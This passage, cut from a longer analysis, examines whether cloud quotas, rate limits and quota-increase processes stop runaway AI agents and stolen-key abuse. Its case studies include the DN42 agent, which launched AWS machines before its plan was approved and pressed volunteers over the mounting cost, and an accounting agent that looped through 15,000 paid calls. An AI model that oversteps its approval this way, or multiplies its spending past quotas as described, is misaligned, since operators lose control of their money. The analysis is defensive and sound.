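| m7i.8xlarge, 32 vCPUs | $0.8179 | 3 years | $21,494 |
| p5.48xlarge, eight H100s | $43.3440 | 1 year | $379,693 |
| p5.48xlarge, eight H100s | $40.4214 | 3 years | $1,062,274 |

The vCPU quotas limit running machines, so they don't prevent an account with no GPU quota from making the last of these commitments. An agent asked to reduce costs might choose it because the longest term has the lowest hourly price. With no upfront payment, there may be no large charge at purchase for a bank to decline.

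Reserved instances do have a quota, which by default is 20 purchases a month in each region. Using it up in one region on three-year reservations for the smallest m7i, at Vantage's price of $0.046 an hour, would commit the customer to about $24,200. Doing this in all 17 default regions in a single month would bring the total to about $411,000 at the same price. AWS also allows 40 reserved databases in most regions and 200 reserved Redshift nodes.

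Google Cloud offers two types of commitment. A customer who commits to particular resources, such as vCPUs or GPUs, needs quota for both the commitment and the resources. A customer who commits to spend a certain amount of money needs no quota, according to Google Cloud. Quotas therefore don't limit how much an agent could commit to spend if it is allowed to make the second type of commitment.

Prepaid GPU time is safer in one respect, because AWS schedules a Capacity Block only after the customer's payment goes through. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, these machines don't count against the on-demand quotas. The main barrier for a new account is therefore their separate quota, which AWS Fundamentals lists as 0 for at least some machine types.

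Once an account has that quota, spending can be very large. In one AWS pricing example, reserving four machines with eight H100s each for 48 hours cost $6,041 in March 2025. The same reservation cost $7,973 at the price listed before an update planned for October 2026. The accounts in an AWS organisation, a group under common management, can together reserve at most 256 machines for any given date. If all 256 had eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, at $112.32 an hour per machine, the theoretical maximum would be $28,754 an hour, or about $690,000 for one day.

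### More accounts, projects and subscriptions

The limit of 256 machines covers several accounts at once, but most quotas apply separately to each account, project or subscription. Ten new AWS accounts could together spend $42.84 an hour on ordinary machines in the default regions, compared with $4.28 for one. Ten pay-as-you-go Azure subscriptions with access to 16 regions would have a theoretical ceiling of $161.28 an hour, or $116,122 over 30 days.

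Google Cloud limits this multiplication with its quota on projects. Microsoft puts no limit on how many subscriptions can belong to one tenant, the directory that holds an organisation's users, but it may still limit how many it opens for a particular customer. The agent would also need permission to create subscriptions and a billing arrangement to charge them to. Without that permission, it could multiply its quota only across the accounts its credentials already reach.

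Unused subscriptions can still increase how much an agent can spend, because Azure customers with enterprise contracts can put subscriptions into a quota group and transfer unused vCPU quota between them. The combined ceiling stays the same, but one subscription can use much more of it. If the agent works in a subscription with 350 vCPUs and nine idle subscriptions have the same quota, transferring all of their quota would give the agent's subscription 3,500 vCPUs in the region and raise its spending ceiling there from $17.64 to $176.40 an hour.

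## Did quotas limit the runaway bills on record?

No one reports that a quota stopped the spending in any of the cases below. The best-documented case, from May 2026, involved machines that a new AWS account could not have launched, so that account's quota must have been far above the default. Most of the money in the other cases went to AI model calls or database reads, which vCPU quotas don't limit.

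### The agent that wanted to scan DN42

DN42 is a volunteer-run network where hobbyists practise the routing technology that runs the internet. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request there, introduced itself as a "friendly AI agent", and said its user wanted an index of the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request and the conversations that followed. The agent asked for an administrator to register it because its instructions barred it from writing code in shared repositories. It had a deadline because its user's AWS key would expire the following week.

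The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission, and the owner agreed. Later that day the agent submitted a proposal to scan a huge block of addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance that quotes Lan Tian at length. The plan called for five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 vCPUs. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* adds that the plan included load balancers and serverless functions.

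No number of machines could have finished this job, so an agent could always find a reason to order another. The block contains 2^120 addresses, and one DN42 member estimated that 2^64 of them would take about a thousand years at full speed.

The agent launched its machines before anyone had accepted the proposal, then reminded the volunteers that the machines were "consuming credits with each passing hour". Lan Tian describes a silent consensus in the chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and its AWS money instead. Members set it pointless calculations and sent it to a fake blog full of random words. They had no duty to the operator, and they were deliberately lengthening T, the time until someone stops the spending.

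After about 24 hours the operator shut the agent down, complaining of "much charges on card". The DN42 mailing list then received an email with the AWS bill total, $6,531.30, and a request for donations in Ethereum, which members refused. The operator later said AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894, a cut of 71%.

The operator blamed repeated deployments of a single template in CloudFormation, AWS's tool for creating a set of resources from one file. Each deployment made another copy of the machines, load balancers and functions, and the earlier copies kept running.

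### What the account's quota must have allowed

The m8g machines count against AWS's standard vCPU quota. Each has 48 vCPUs, so five need 240. With an applied quota of 5 vCPUs, AWS would have refused the first machine. Spreading the five across regions wouldn't have helped the agent, because each region would still have needed a quota of at least 48.

CloudFormation normally undoes a deployment when part of it fails, so if a quota had blocked the machine, CloudFormation would probably have removed that copy's load balancers and functions too. The agent could have rewritten the template to use tiny machines. But even if it had then filled the default quota in all 17 default regions, its machines would have cost about $103 a day at the m7i price used earlier.

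The operator's quota was therefore at least 48 vCPUs in some region, and at least 240 if all five machines ran in the same one. An old account, an earlier request or automatic growth could each explain a quota that high. Neither the account's quota nor its region is public, although members of the chat channel guessed that the region was Singapore.

The planned machines would have cost far less than the bill. AWS charges about $2.15 an hour for an m8g.12xlarge in Northern Virginia, so five of them cost about $259 for 24 hours. At the m7i price, the same 240 vCPUs would cost $290. Even if prices in the operator's region were a quarter higher, the five m8g machines would have cost only about $323.

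The table shows what more copies would have cost, at the Virginia price, if every machine had run for the full day.

| Machines | vCPUs needed | Cost for 24 hours | Why this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | $259 | The agent's plan |
| 24 | 1,152 | $1,241 | The most that fit under AWS's published default from 2019 |
| 30 | 1,440 | $1,551 | A DN42 member's remark about "30 aws servers" |
| 125 | 6,000 | $6,463 | Roughly what it would take for machines alone to explain the bill |

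Machines could have made up the whole bill only if the account had a quota of around 6,000 vCPUs, in one region or across several. This is possible, since Cloudsoft's lightly used account had a limit of 4,032. With a quota of 1,152, machines could have made up less than a fifth of the bill, and the rest would have to come from other charges.

Load balancers and functions are two candidates, and outgoing data is a third, since AWS charges for it by the gigabyte. At 100 gigabits per second, the cluster would have sent 45,000 gigabytes an hour, so each cent charged per gigabyte would have added $450 an hour. There is no evidence that the agent ever scanned at that speed, and the operator was still asking the volunteers to accept the proposal after shutting the agent down. Still, an agent can run up a charge like this with a few machines, and the vCPU quota does not limit it.

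A quota may also have blocked some of the later copies without anyone mentioning it. If so, it limited the damage, but at a level too high to help the operator much.

### How far to trust the DN42 story

Outsiders cannot check the figures used in the arithmetic above. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, points out that viewing the original request requires signing in and that the email is missing from the public archive. The amount of the bill, the later reduction and the explanation about the template all come from the operator. Lan Tian's article gives the bill as both $6,531.30 and $6,531.10.

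The operator also had a motive to exaggerate, because they gave the figure while asking for money. One DN42 member had suspected a scam on the first day, partly because the agent mentioned a deadline and AWS for no obvious reason, though they couldn't see what anyone would gain. The agent's own reports are no more reliable. Its plan for five machines doesn't match the cause that the operator later gave, and an agent's report that it has launched a cluster can be false.

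Lan Tian saw directly how the agent behaved towards the volunteers, but the spending, though plausible, is unproven. The case is therefore better evidence of how an agent can multiply an order than of how much that costs. Kelly adds that nobody knows whether the operator had set any budget alerts, so the case can't show that such alerts failed.

### A $14,000 day without a single new machine

InfoQ discusses the DN42 case alongside one from a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of the agency's virtual machines and used them to call Claude models through AWS's Bedrock service. The charge for one day was $14,000.

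Thieves ran up this bill, not an agent. The agency had built an experimental chatbot on Bedrock with keys it already had. It expected to pay less than $100, because the chatbot was meant to use Haiku, a small and cheap Claude model. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that customers used to enable each model, so the thieves could call the expensive models too. A runaway agent with the same keys could have made the same calls.

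A vCPU quota of zero would not have reduced the agency's bill, because AWS ran the models on its own machines and the attackers didn't need to launch any. Thieves who mine cryptocurrency, by contrast, have to launch machines in the victim's account and keep them hidden for days. InfoQ makes this comparison to explain why attackers value model access, but the same difference means that vCPU limits hinder miners and not people who steal model calls.

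The quota that applied limited the rate of model use. The $14,000 bill averages $583 an hour over 24 hours. At the earlier example price of $10 per million tokens, a quota of 1 million tokens a minute would have allowed all of that spending. A quota of 10,000 tokens a minute would have held the day's bill to $144, and that limit may well have been enough for a small chatbot.

InfoQ doesn't report what the agency's rate quota was or whether AWS refused any calls. It says the credit card charge alerted the customer, as in the DN42 case, because AWS's billing data can run a day behind.

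### The accounting agent and its 15,000 calls

A larger bill came from an agent that nobody had attacked. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in detail. An unnamed financial company had an agent looking for anomalies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to a paid service in under an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

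That is roughly $3.33 a call at 250 calls a minute. An agent would need nearly a million vCPUs to spend $50,000 an hour on ordinary virtual machines at the m7i price. Even an Azure customer with an Enterprise Agreement has a total default quota of 5,600 vCPUs across 16 regions.

Churchill doesn't identify the service that charged for the calls. If it was an AI model at $10 per million tokens, each call used about 333,000 tokens, and the account's rate quota must have allowed at least 83 million tokens a minute. Normally, only heavy users get a quota that high. The service could just as well have been something else with a high price per request and either a limit on requests alone or no limit.

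A cap on requests could have helped. At 60 calls a minute, the same hour would have cost about $12,000. But the cap would only have slowed the agent, and $12,000 an hour is still a lot to lose before someone notices. Churchill argues for a budget that the agent's software checks before every paid call and that halts the agent when the money runs out. This fits the failure better than any request cap, because the cost of the calls mattered more than their number. Churchill's firm runs agents this way, so Churchill has an interest in recommending it.

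### When the provider raises the limit

Two customers of Google's Gemini models lost money even though their accounts had dollar limits. Rod Danan, who runs an interview-preparation company, received a bill for $10,138 after attackers used a stolen key for about 30 minutes. Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney, believed he had a $250 cap but woke to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars. According to *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time — even Google* (2026), Google's automated systems had moved both accounts to higher billing tiers because of their payment history, which raised their effective limits to as high as $100,000 without the customers' explicit consent.

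Google refunded both after the technology site The Register reported the cases. At Danan's rate of spending, a firm $250 cap would have stopped the attackers in under a minute. These ceilings failed because the provider enforced a different value from the one the customer remembered. They are closer to spending caps than to quotas, but quotas can fail the same way.

Stolen model access can cost far more than this. The security industry calls using someone else's account to run language models "LLMjacking." eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports Google's finding that such thefts have led to fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 a day.

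### The $72,000 Cloud Run bill of 2020

Software ran up runaway bills before language models were choosing its steps. In the 2020 post *We Burnt $72K testing Firebase + Cloud Run and almost went Bankrupt*, Sudeep Chauhan, the founder of a small startup, described a test that cost $72,000 in less than a day. The program read web pages and followed the links it found, with nothing to stop it from looping. It ran on Cloud Run and stored its results in Firestore, a Google database that charges for each read and write. Chauhan had set a $7 budget, but it only sent alerts.

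Cloud Run's default limit of 1,000 copies of the program did apply, but it was too high to protect a small test. Most of the bill came from the database. The program made about 116 billion reads, which cost $69,600 at $0.06 per 100,000. The cap on copies limited those reads only indirectly, by restricting how many copies could make them.

Chauhan calculated that a maximum of two copies would have cut the bill by a factor of 500, to $144. This assumes that the test would have run for the same length of time and that costs rise in proportion to the number of copies, which is only roughly true. Still, the default maximum was hundreds of times larger than the job needed, and Chauhan could have lowered it beforehand. Chauhan shut the services down by hand, and Google waived the bill.

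### Thieves who look up the quota first

Attackers treat quotas as a constraint. In December 2025, AWS's security team described a cryptomining campaign in which thieves with stolen credentials checked the account's EC2 quotas before launching anything. They also sent launch requests in a test mode that checks permissions without starting a machine. An account with a large unused quota is worth more to a thief than one limited to 5 vCPUs.

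Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers an intrusion in which a quota may have constrained the attacker. The attacker got into a company's cloud environment with a leaked access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code, and then set up AI services and powerful machines. According to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, the attacker next sought more GPU capacity. The victim's GPU quota may have run out, but a hardware shortage or simply wanting more computing power would also explain this.

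### Why the record makes quotas look useless

The table brings together the cases with a known bill. "None reported" means only that the published accounts mention no refusal.

| Case | Bill | What the money bought | Limit that applied | Did it refuse anything? | What ended the spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent, May 2026 | $6,531, later $1,894 | Machines, load balancers, functions and possibly data transfer | vCPU quota, at least 48 in one region | None reported | Operator saw card charges |
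| Agency's stolen Bedrock keys | $14,000 | AI model calls | Rate quota on model use, value unknown | None reported | Customer saw a card charge |
| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | About $50,000 | Calls to an unnamed paid service | Unknown | None reported | Not stated |
| Danan's stolen Gemini key | $10,138, refunded | AI model calls | Spending ceiling, which Google had raised | None reported | Not stated |
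| Chauhan's Cloud Run test, 2020 | $72,000, waived | Mostly database reads | 1,000 copies of the program | None reported | Chauhan shut it down |

The bills on record overrepresent quota failures, because a runaway agent is reported only when its bill is large, and the bill is large only if no quota stopped the agent early. Suppose that 1,000 agents run out of control in a year and quotas stop 990 of them before they have spent $100. The other ten run up five-figure bills and make the news. Anyone who studied only those ten would find that quotas had failed every time, although they had worked in 99% of cases.

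Quota refusals do leave a record, but it looks like a complaint. The customer whose new AWS account couldn't launch a single GPU machine asked for help on a forum, and had no reason to see the refusal as protection. An unattended agent that gets the same error may leave only a log entry.

Money and publicity further distort the record. The DN42 operator wanted donations, and Google paid its refunds after a journalist wrote about the bills. Customers who can absorb a loss have less reason to publicise it, and the financial company in Mandiant's report stayed anonymous. Firms that sell controls for agents then retell the worst cases.

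A single case is still enough to show that a kind of spending can get past a vCPU quota, but the cases can't show how often this happens. The providers' records of refused launches would be a better guide, although most refusals presumably affect customers who wanted the machine and would have paid for it. To estimate how much quotas save, someone would have to pick out the requests that the account's owner never meant to make.

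## Does request throttling slow a provisioning loop?

When a loop launches machines, throttling slows it by seconds or minutes, which is rarely long enough to save much money. On AWS, a loop that ordered one 2-vCPU machine per call could fill a quota of 1,152 vCPUs in under five minutes. If it ordered in bulk, a single call would be enough.

### How a token bucket works

AWS and Microsoft both limit requests with a method called a token bucket. (These tokens have nothing to do with the pieces of text that AI models read.)

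1. The bucket starts full, with B tokens.
2. Each request removes one token. For some operations, AWS keeps a second bucket that loses one token for every machine in the request.
3. The provider adds tokens at a fixed rate, r per second, and discards any that don't fit.
4. When the bucket is empty, the provider refuses requests until more tokens arrive.

The most requests that the provider can accept in t seconds, starting from a full bucket, is therefore

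N ≤ B + r × t

For example, the AWS request that lists a customer's dedicated hosts draws on a bucket of 100 tokens, which refills at 20 per second. A program can send 100 of these requests at once and 20 a second after that, or 1,300 in the first minute. If the program then stops, the bucket refills in five seconds.

### What the three providers allow

| Limit | Bucket size | Refill | Counted per |
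|---|---|---|---|
| AWS EC2, launch requests | 5 | 2 per second | Account and region |
| AWS EC2, machines launched | 1,000 | 2 per second | Account and region |
| Azure Resource Manager, write requests | 200 | 10 per second | Credential, subscription and region |
| Azure compute service, requests to create a machine | 1,500 | 500 per minute | Subscription and region |
| Google Compute Engine, requests that create, change or delete regional resources | No figure given | Every minute | Project and region |

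The AWS figures come from its guide for the European Sovereign Cloud. The China edition lists the same limits on machines launched, but AWS warns that maximum request rates may vary by region.

An Azure request has to pass two limits, one in Resource Manager and one in the compute service. Resource Manager limits each credential separately, and Microsoft caps all the credentials in a subscription at 15 times the individual limit. Free and trial customers may get lower limits. The compute service counts requests from everyone in the subscription together, according to the China edition of Microsoft's guide. For an agent with one credential, Resource Manager's limit is tighter for the first 13 minutes and the compute service's is tighter after that. The agent could create up to 800 machines in the first minute and 31,500 in the first hour. If it also sent a separate request to create a network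 interface for each machine, Microsoft's limit of 1,000 network changes per five minutes would reduce the hourly total to about 12,000.

Google counts requests in fixed one-minute intervals, according to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits*. The full quota resets at the start of each minute, so a loop can use one minute's quota at 10:00:59 and another at 10:01:00. Google also limits how many operations can run at once. Its *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas* gives a default of 500 per project and region for most operations, but creating and deleting machines have separate limits.

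### How fast a loop could launch machines on AWS

Suppose no allocation quota applies, AWS has enough hardware, and a loop orders the smallest m7i machines, which each have 2 vCPUs and cost $0.1008 an hour. The bucket for requests limits the loop if it orders one machine per call, but only the bucket for machines limits it if it orders hundreds per call.

| Time since the start | Machines, one per call | Cost per hour | Machines, in bulk | Cost per hour |
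|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7 | $0.71 | 1,002 | $101 |
| 1 minute | 125 | $12.60 | 1,120 | $113 |
| 1 hour | 7,205 | $726 | 8,200 | $827 |

The cost columns show the hourly cost of the machines running at that moment. The bill for the first hour would be lower, about $363 for the loop that orders machines one at a time and $464 for the loop that orders in bulk, because most of the machines start partway through the hour. With 32-vCPU machines, every figure would be 16 times higher. AWS also keeps separate buckets in each region, so a bulk loop working in all 17 default regions could start about 17,000 machines in the first second.

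An allocation quota would stop either loop much earlier. The next table shows how long each loop would take to fill a new account's default quota and the larger quota an older account might have.

| Quota | Machine size | Machines that fit | Time, one per call | Time, in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 vCPUs | 2 vCPUs | 2 | Immediate | Immediate |
| 1,152 vCPUs | 2 vCPUs | 576 | 4 minutes 46 seconds | Immediate |
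| 1,152 vCPUs | 32 vCPUs | 36 | 16 seconds | Immediate |

In the slowest of these cases, the delay from throttling saves the owner about $2.30. Once the quota is full, the machines cost $58.06 an hour.

Many agents would never reach the rate quota. If a language model takes five seconds to choose each step and launches one machine per step, it makes 12 launch requests a minute. AWS allows a sustained 120 a minute. Throttling matters when the agent writes a script that sends requests without waiting for the model.

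The DN42 agent probably stayed far below the limit too. Even if its whole bill was for machines, it would have needed only about one deployment an hour to reach that total.

### One request, many machines

Each EC2 launch request specifies how many machines to start. AWS's *RunInstances* advises customers who need 500 machines to send five requests for 100 each, because smaller batches start faster. A loop that followed this advice would use the five tokens in a full request bucket to launch 500 machines, and would reach 1,000 in under three seconds.

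Google allows even larger requests. A single call can create up to 5,000 identical machines and counts as one request against the rate quota, according to Google Cloud's *About bulk creation of VMs*. A project can have at most 8,000 machines being created at once. Google checks quota and hardware first and immediately refuses a request that isn't feasible. An oversized bulk request may therefore create no machines, while a loop that requests one machine at a time continues until it reaches the quota.

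An agent can also multiply its requests with a template, a saved description of what to create. An AWS launch template stores the settings for a machine, and a single CloudFormation deployment can create many resources.

An autoscaling group is a set of machines that the provider keeps at a chosen size. An agent can raise that size from 2 to 200 with one request, and the provider then launches the other 198. Providers also throttle these requests, as AWS's *How do I keep my Auto Scaling API calls from being throttled?* explains, but the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of machines. Azure calls its version a scale set and accepts a burst of 375 creation requests, then 125 a minute, in each subscription and region. These limits are a quarter of those for single machines, but each scale set can contain many machines.

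### What client libraries do after a refusal

Programs usually call a cloud provider through a client library, code that the provider supplies for the purpose. AWS's libraries automatically retry a request that AWS has throttled. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the delay before each retry as

delay = random number from 0 to 1 × the smaller of 20 seconds and 2^k seconds

Here k is 0 for the first retry and 1 for the second, so the average delays are half a second and one second. The growing delay gives the bucket time to refill, and the random factor prevents many programs from retrying at the same moment. By default, the library returns an error after three attempts in total.

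EC2 adds two launch tokens every second, so a retry will often succeed if nobody else in the account is launching machines. The agent may then get only a slightly slow response, with no sign that AWS refused the first attempt. AWS's list of errors for automatic retries doesn't include the one for a full vCPU quota, so the agent should get that error immediately.

The library also limits its own retries with an allowance of 500 tokens. Each retry after throttling uses 5, and the library gets them back if the retry succeeds. After 100 failed retries in a row, it stops retrying and returns every error. This doesn't restrain a runaway agent much, because the allowance never blocks a new request. AWS offers an "adaptive" mode that can also delay new requests, but doesn't recommend it as a general default.

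These rules are part of an update that AWS planned to make the default in November 2026. Some older libraries had no standard retry budget and would use all their attempts no matter how many requests were failing.

A retry can also launch a duplicate machine. AWS attaches an identifier to each launch request so that it can recognise a repeat. If the library resends the same request after a lost reply, AWS doesn't launch a second machine. But if the agent assumes the launch failed and writes a new request, that request normally gets a new identifier, and AWS treats it as a separate launch.

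Retrying too quickly can make throttling much more severe. GitLab, which hosts code, creates machines on Google Cloud to run its customers' automated builds and tests. Its *Investigate and possibly improve response to GCP API rate limiting* describes an error at Google that cut GitLab's quota for read requests to about a fifth of what it had been using. GitLab expected to keep at least 20% of its earlier throughput, but the number of running jobs fell below 10%. It suspected that its software was retrying too quickly, but hadn't confirmed this. The incident also shows that a limit on read requests can delay the creation of machines, because software has to check on the machines it has ordered.

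### Can a loop block its own cleanup?

Throttling can slow a provisioning loop on Google Cloud, where requests to create, change and delete machines all draw on the same rate quota within a project and region. Google Cloud's *Use simplified API quota metrics in Cloud Monitoring* confirms that the newer version of the quota also combines these requests. Requests from the web console and the command line count too, so if an agent is sending creation requests as fast as it can, Google may refuse the owner's deletion requests.

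The quota refills every minute, but the agent can use it up again, so the owner needs to stop the agent, wait for the next minute and then delete the machines. Google Cloud warns that a retry loop without growing delays can harm every other system in the same project, and recommends splitting applications across projects. That would protect the owner's other work, but not the cleanup, which has to happen in the agent's project.

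AWS limits launches and terminations separately. An account can terminate 1,000 machines at once and then 20 a second, which is ten times the launch rate. An owner who stopped the bulk loop after an hour could terminate all 8,200 machines in six minutes by putting many in each request, or in 27 minutes by sending one request per machine.

The owner first has to find the machines, and the agent can interfere with that. An agent that constantly checks whether its machines have started may use up the account's allowance for listing them. AWS counts all users' requests against the account, so the owner's command-line tool could fail as well. But a request for a filtered or paginated list has a larger allowance, and AWS throttles many of the web console's read requests separately. According to Broadcom's *AWS API Rate Throttling log entries*, written for users of its cloud-management tool CloudHealth,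 one application affects another only if both make the same kind of request in the same region at the same time.

Azure also has separate buckets for creating and deleting machines, in both Resource Manager and the compute service. But switching a machine off counts as an update, so an agent that keeps updating machines could delay an owner trying to switch them off. Deallocating them uses the deletion bucket. Network resources are more of a problem because Microsoft puts writes and deletions under one limit, so a loop that keeps creating them could slow their removal.

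When someone deletes the machines in an autoscaling group, AWS and Google Cloud launch replacements to restore the group's size. To prevent this, the owner has to delete the group or set its size to zero. Azure doesn't restore the old size, because it lowers a scale set's size when someone deletes machines from it.

### When throttling limits the damage

AWS describes rate limits as a way to protect the performance and availability of the service. A rate limit is a poor substitute for an allocation quota because the number of machines it allows, B + r × t, keeps growing for as long as the loop runs. After a day, the EC2 limits would have allowed 173,800 machines.

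Throttling helps most when each request launches something cheap and someone is monitoring the loop. A loop that launches one small machine per call for a minute leaves its owner with 125 machines to delete, which together cost $12.60 an hour. If each machine had eight H100s, those launched in the first second alone would cost $385 an hour.

Throttling can also help where the allocation quota is too high to matter. An agent with one credential would need at least 83 minutes to create all the premium disks that Azure allows in a region, though it could create the first 200 at once.

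Rate quotas limit spending on AI model calls but do little to limit long-term purchases. AWS accepts a burst of five requests to buy reserved instances, then five more each second, so an agent could use up a region's default monthly quota of 20 purchases in three seconds.

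## How do providers decide whether to raise a quota?

Cloud providers process most quota increase requests automatically and leave larger or harder ones to staff. Their published criteria cover the customer's history and billing and whether hardware is available, but not whether the customer's management wanted the increase. Some quotas also rise with use, without a request.

### From request to decision

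The table draws on AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, Google Cloud's overview of quotas and Microsoft's guide to quotas for machine families.

| Stage | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information requested | Service, quota and new value | New value, sometimes with a description and contact details | New limit, or a target percentage of use |
| Handled automatically | Smaller increases, usually | Most requests | Adjustable quotas |
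| Handled by staff | Larger increases | Some requests | Non-adjustable quotas, and requests that failed automatically |
| Possible outcomes | Approval, partial approval or denial | Approval or denial, sometimes with a demand for advance payment | Approval, or a link for opening a support request |
| Time | Perhaps a couple of days | Not stated | Usually a few minutes for adjustable quotas |

### AWS: how large is a "smaller" increase?

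AWS is inconsistent about who reviews quota requests. It says on one page that it usually approves smaller increases automatically, but its *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes manual requests as going to support staff for human review. AWS's guide also gives no figure for what counts as a smaller increase.

AWS's example command for requesting an increase has no field for a reason. For GPU machines, AWS suggests listing the machine types in a "use case description" to speed up the request. It also recommends requesting enough vCPUs to cover current and planned use, plus a buffer of 10% to 30%. A customer who needs 200 vCPUs might therefore request 260, and an agent could use the spare 60 for about $3 an hour at the m7i price.

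A program can check the status of a quota request after sending it. AWS's *RequestedServiceQuotaChange* (2019) lists the possible statuses, including pending, approved and denied. "Denied" means that the automated tool can't approve the request and the customer should contact support, so it isn't necessarily final.

Some services approve increases faster. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB now supports auto-approval of quota adjustments* (2025) announced that requests to raise throughput quotas on DynamoDB, a managed database, could be approved automatically within minutes. Until February 2025, support staff reviewed these requests. Throughput includes database reads, which made up most of Chauhan's bill.

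AWS sometimes mentions the customer's bill when it refuses a quota increase. Gruntwork, a company that sells ready-made AWS setups, quotes one refusal in *AWS has denied a quota increase request for the Reference Architecture*. AWS wrote that limits help customers "gradually ramp up activity and avoid large bills", and offered to reconsider once it had a longer record of the account's use. Ziva, which had asked for more AI model quota on Bedrock, received a refusal with nearly the same wording. So AWS considers the risk of an accidental bill, but judges it by past use.

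### Google Cloud: secret criteria and referrals to sales

Google's automated systems evaluate quota requests based on the hardware available, how long the customer has used Google Cloud, and "other factors". Google keeps the full criteria secret to prevent manipulation. It passes some requests to human reviewers, who can consider the customer's circumstances. If Google asks for advance payment, it credits the money against future charges.

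According to Google Cloud, a request sent by a program can include a justification and a contact email. When a request needs review, Google emails an acknowledgement and later the decision. Asking for several increases at once can slow the review, and customers who want more than the maximum shown on screen may have to fill in a separate form.

Customers request extra projects, each with its own quotas, through a different process. Google's *How to request more project quota* says the company considers what most legitimate customers use, the requester's history and any past penalties for abuse. Google's confirmation message is signed "Trust & Safety" and gives a typical reply time of about two business days.

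Some customers can't request a quota increase at all. Google Cloud lists the reasons as a missing or invalid billing account, too little usage history, a quota that doesn't support increases, and "other". In the forum post *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a customer with active billing wanted one GPU, at an expected cost of $35 to $140 a month. The console allowed only a value "between 0 and 0", and Google's system automatically rejected the same request from the command line.

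Google may also refer the customer to its sales team. *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey* describes a student who wanted one T4 GPU for a college project and got this referral. Google then checked the student's identity, but passing the check didn't change the quota. After three days, billing support sent the student back to sales. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, another customer, miend, reached the sales team, which declined to help with a personal project and suggested technical support.

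These referrals are frustrating for customers, but they do put a person between the request and the GPU.

### Azure: an answer in minutes, or a ticket

An Azure customer can request a new limit for an adjustable quota either as a number or as the percentage of the new limit that current use would fill. If a subscription uses 90 vCPUs and the customer chooses 50%, the new limit would be 180. Because this request scales with current use, the same percentage would produce a larger request if a runaway agent had already filled the quota.

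When Microsoft approves more quota for one machine family, it automatically raises the regional total too. Other families with quota left can then use the extra room. Suppose a subscription is limited to 350 vCPUs in the region and 350 in each family, and Microsoft raises the D-series quota and the regional total to 500. An agent could use the additional 150 for E-series machines, as long as its E-series total stayed within 350.

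Microsoft can mark a quota as unavailable for increase and suggest another family or region. Customers need to file a support request to raise non-adjustable quotas, such as the total number of virtual machines. Microsoft's *Support escalation guide* also directs customers to support when Microsoft has restricted their access to a region or when an automated request fails.

Customers can automate even the support request. Microsoft offers one API for requesting quota and another for opening support tickets, though the second requires a higher-level support plan. Requesting an increase is free.

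### Three customers who couldn't get a GPU

*Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing* (Tim, June 2025) describes a week of failed requests for ten T4 and A100 GPUs in three US regions of Azure. Microsoft closed the support tickets within minutes without a reply. A Microsoft moderator blamed limited capacity and high demand, and advised asking one to three months ahead. The moderator said an Enterprise Agreement could improve a customer's chances but wouldn't guarantee approval.

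Rebelo, an amateur learning 3D modelling, posted *Quota increase appeal* on AWS's forum around August 2025. Rebelo had a quota of 0 for the machine they needed, and AWS had refused to raise it. Someone with an AWS badge recommended explaining the work, why Rebelo had chosen that machine and how much they expected to use it. The same person added that a first response typically takes 24 to 48 hours.

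*Cloud Run GPU Quota Not Activated After 50+ Hours on Paid Account* (2026) describes an account that moved from Google's free trial to paid billing on 22 January 2026. More than two days later, its quota for L4 GPUs was still 0 in five regions. The console marked the quota as not adjustable, so the customer couldn't request an increase. Billing support had advised waiting for Google to activate the quota automatically.

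These posts show how requests fail but not how often, because customers who get their GPUs have little reason to write to a forum. Nobody outside the providers knows how many requests succeed.

### What customers guess about the criteria

Because providers explain so little, customers try to work out the rules themselves. In *Vertex AI Quota Increase Blocked (Service Usage History Error)*, Google refused quota increases to two customers who wanted to use Claude models on its AI platform, citing their "service usage history". One planned to try again when their project was 30 days old. Google documents usage history as a criterion, but its list of reasons gives no number of days.

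The other customer in that thread believed that Google wanted a record of cash payments, which a startup running on free credits doesn't have. *Blocked by Automated GPU Quota Denials on Academic/Research Grant* contains a similar theory from a researcher who used the project's only GPU all the time. Google instantly refused a second one, and the researcher suspected that a risk-detection system rejected projects paid for by grants. Google's published criteria don't mention grants or credits, though "other factors" could include them.

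There is a little more support for this idea on Azure. A moderator on Microsoft's forum, answering Vo Van Nam (2026), recommended a manual review because the customer was using sponsorship credits. This is one moderator's advice, not a published rule.

In a post on AWS's forum titled *How can I get GPU quota?*, a customer who wanted a single large GPU machine wondered whether AWS took requests seriously only from customers who paid for support. AWS had referred the customer to an account manager. AWS says that quota requests don't receive priority support, and Ziva's request was refused after it had upgraded to a paid business plan.

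### Increases that nobody requests

AWS and Google can also raise quotas in response to use. The table compares EC2's built-in quota increases with two optional features, AWS's auto-adjust mode and Google's quota adjuster.

| | EC2 on-demand quotas | AWS auto-adjust mode | Google's quota adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns it on | AWS, by default | The customer | The customer |
| Trigger | Use within a region; no threshold given | Use above 80% or 95% of the quota | Peak use close to the quota; no percentage given |
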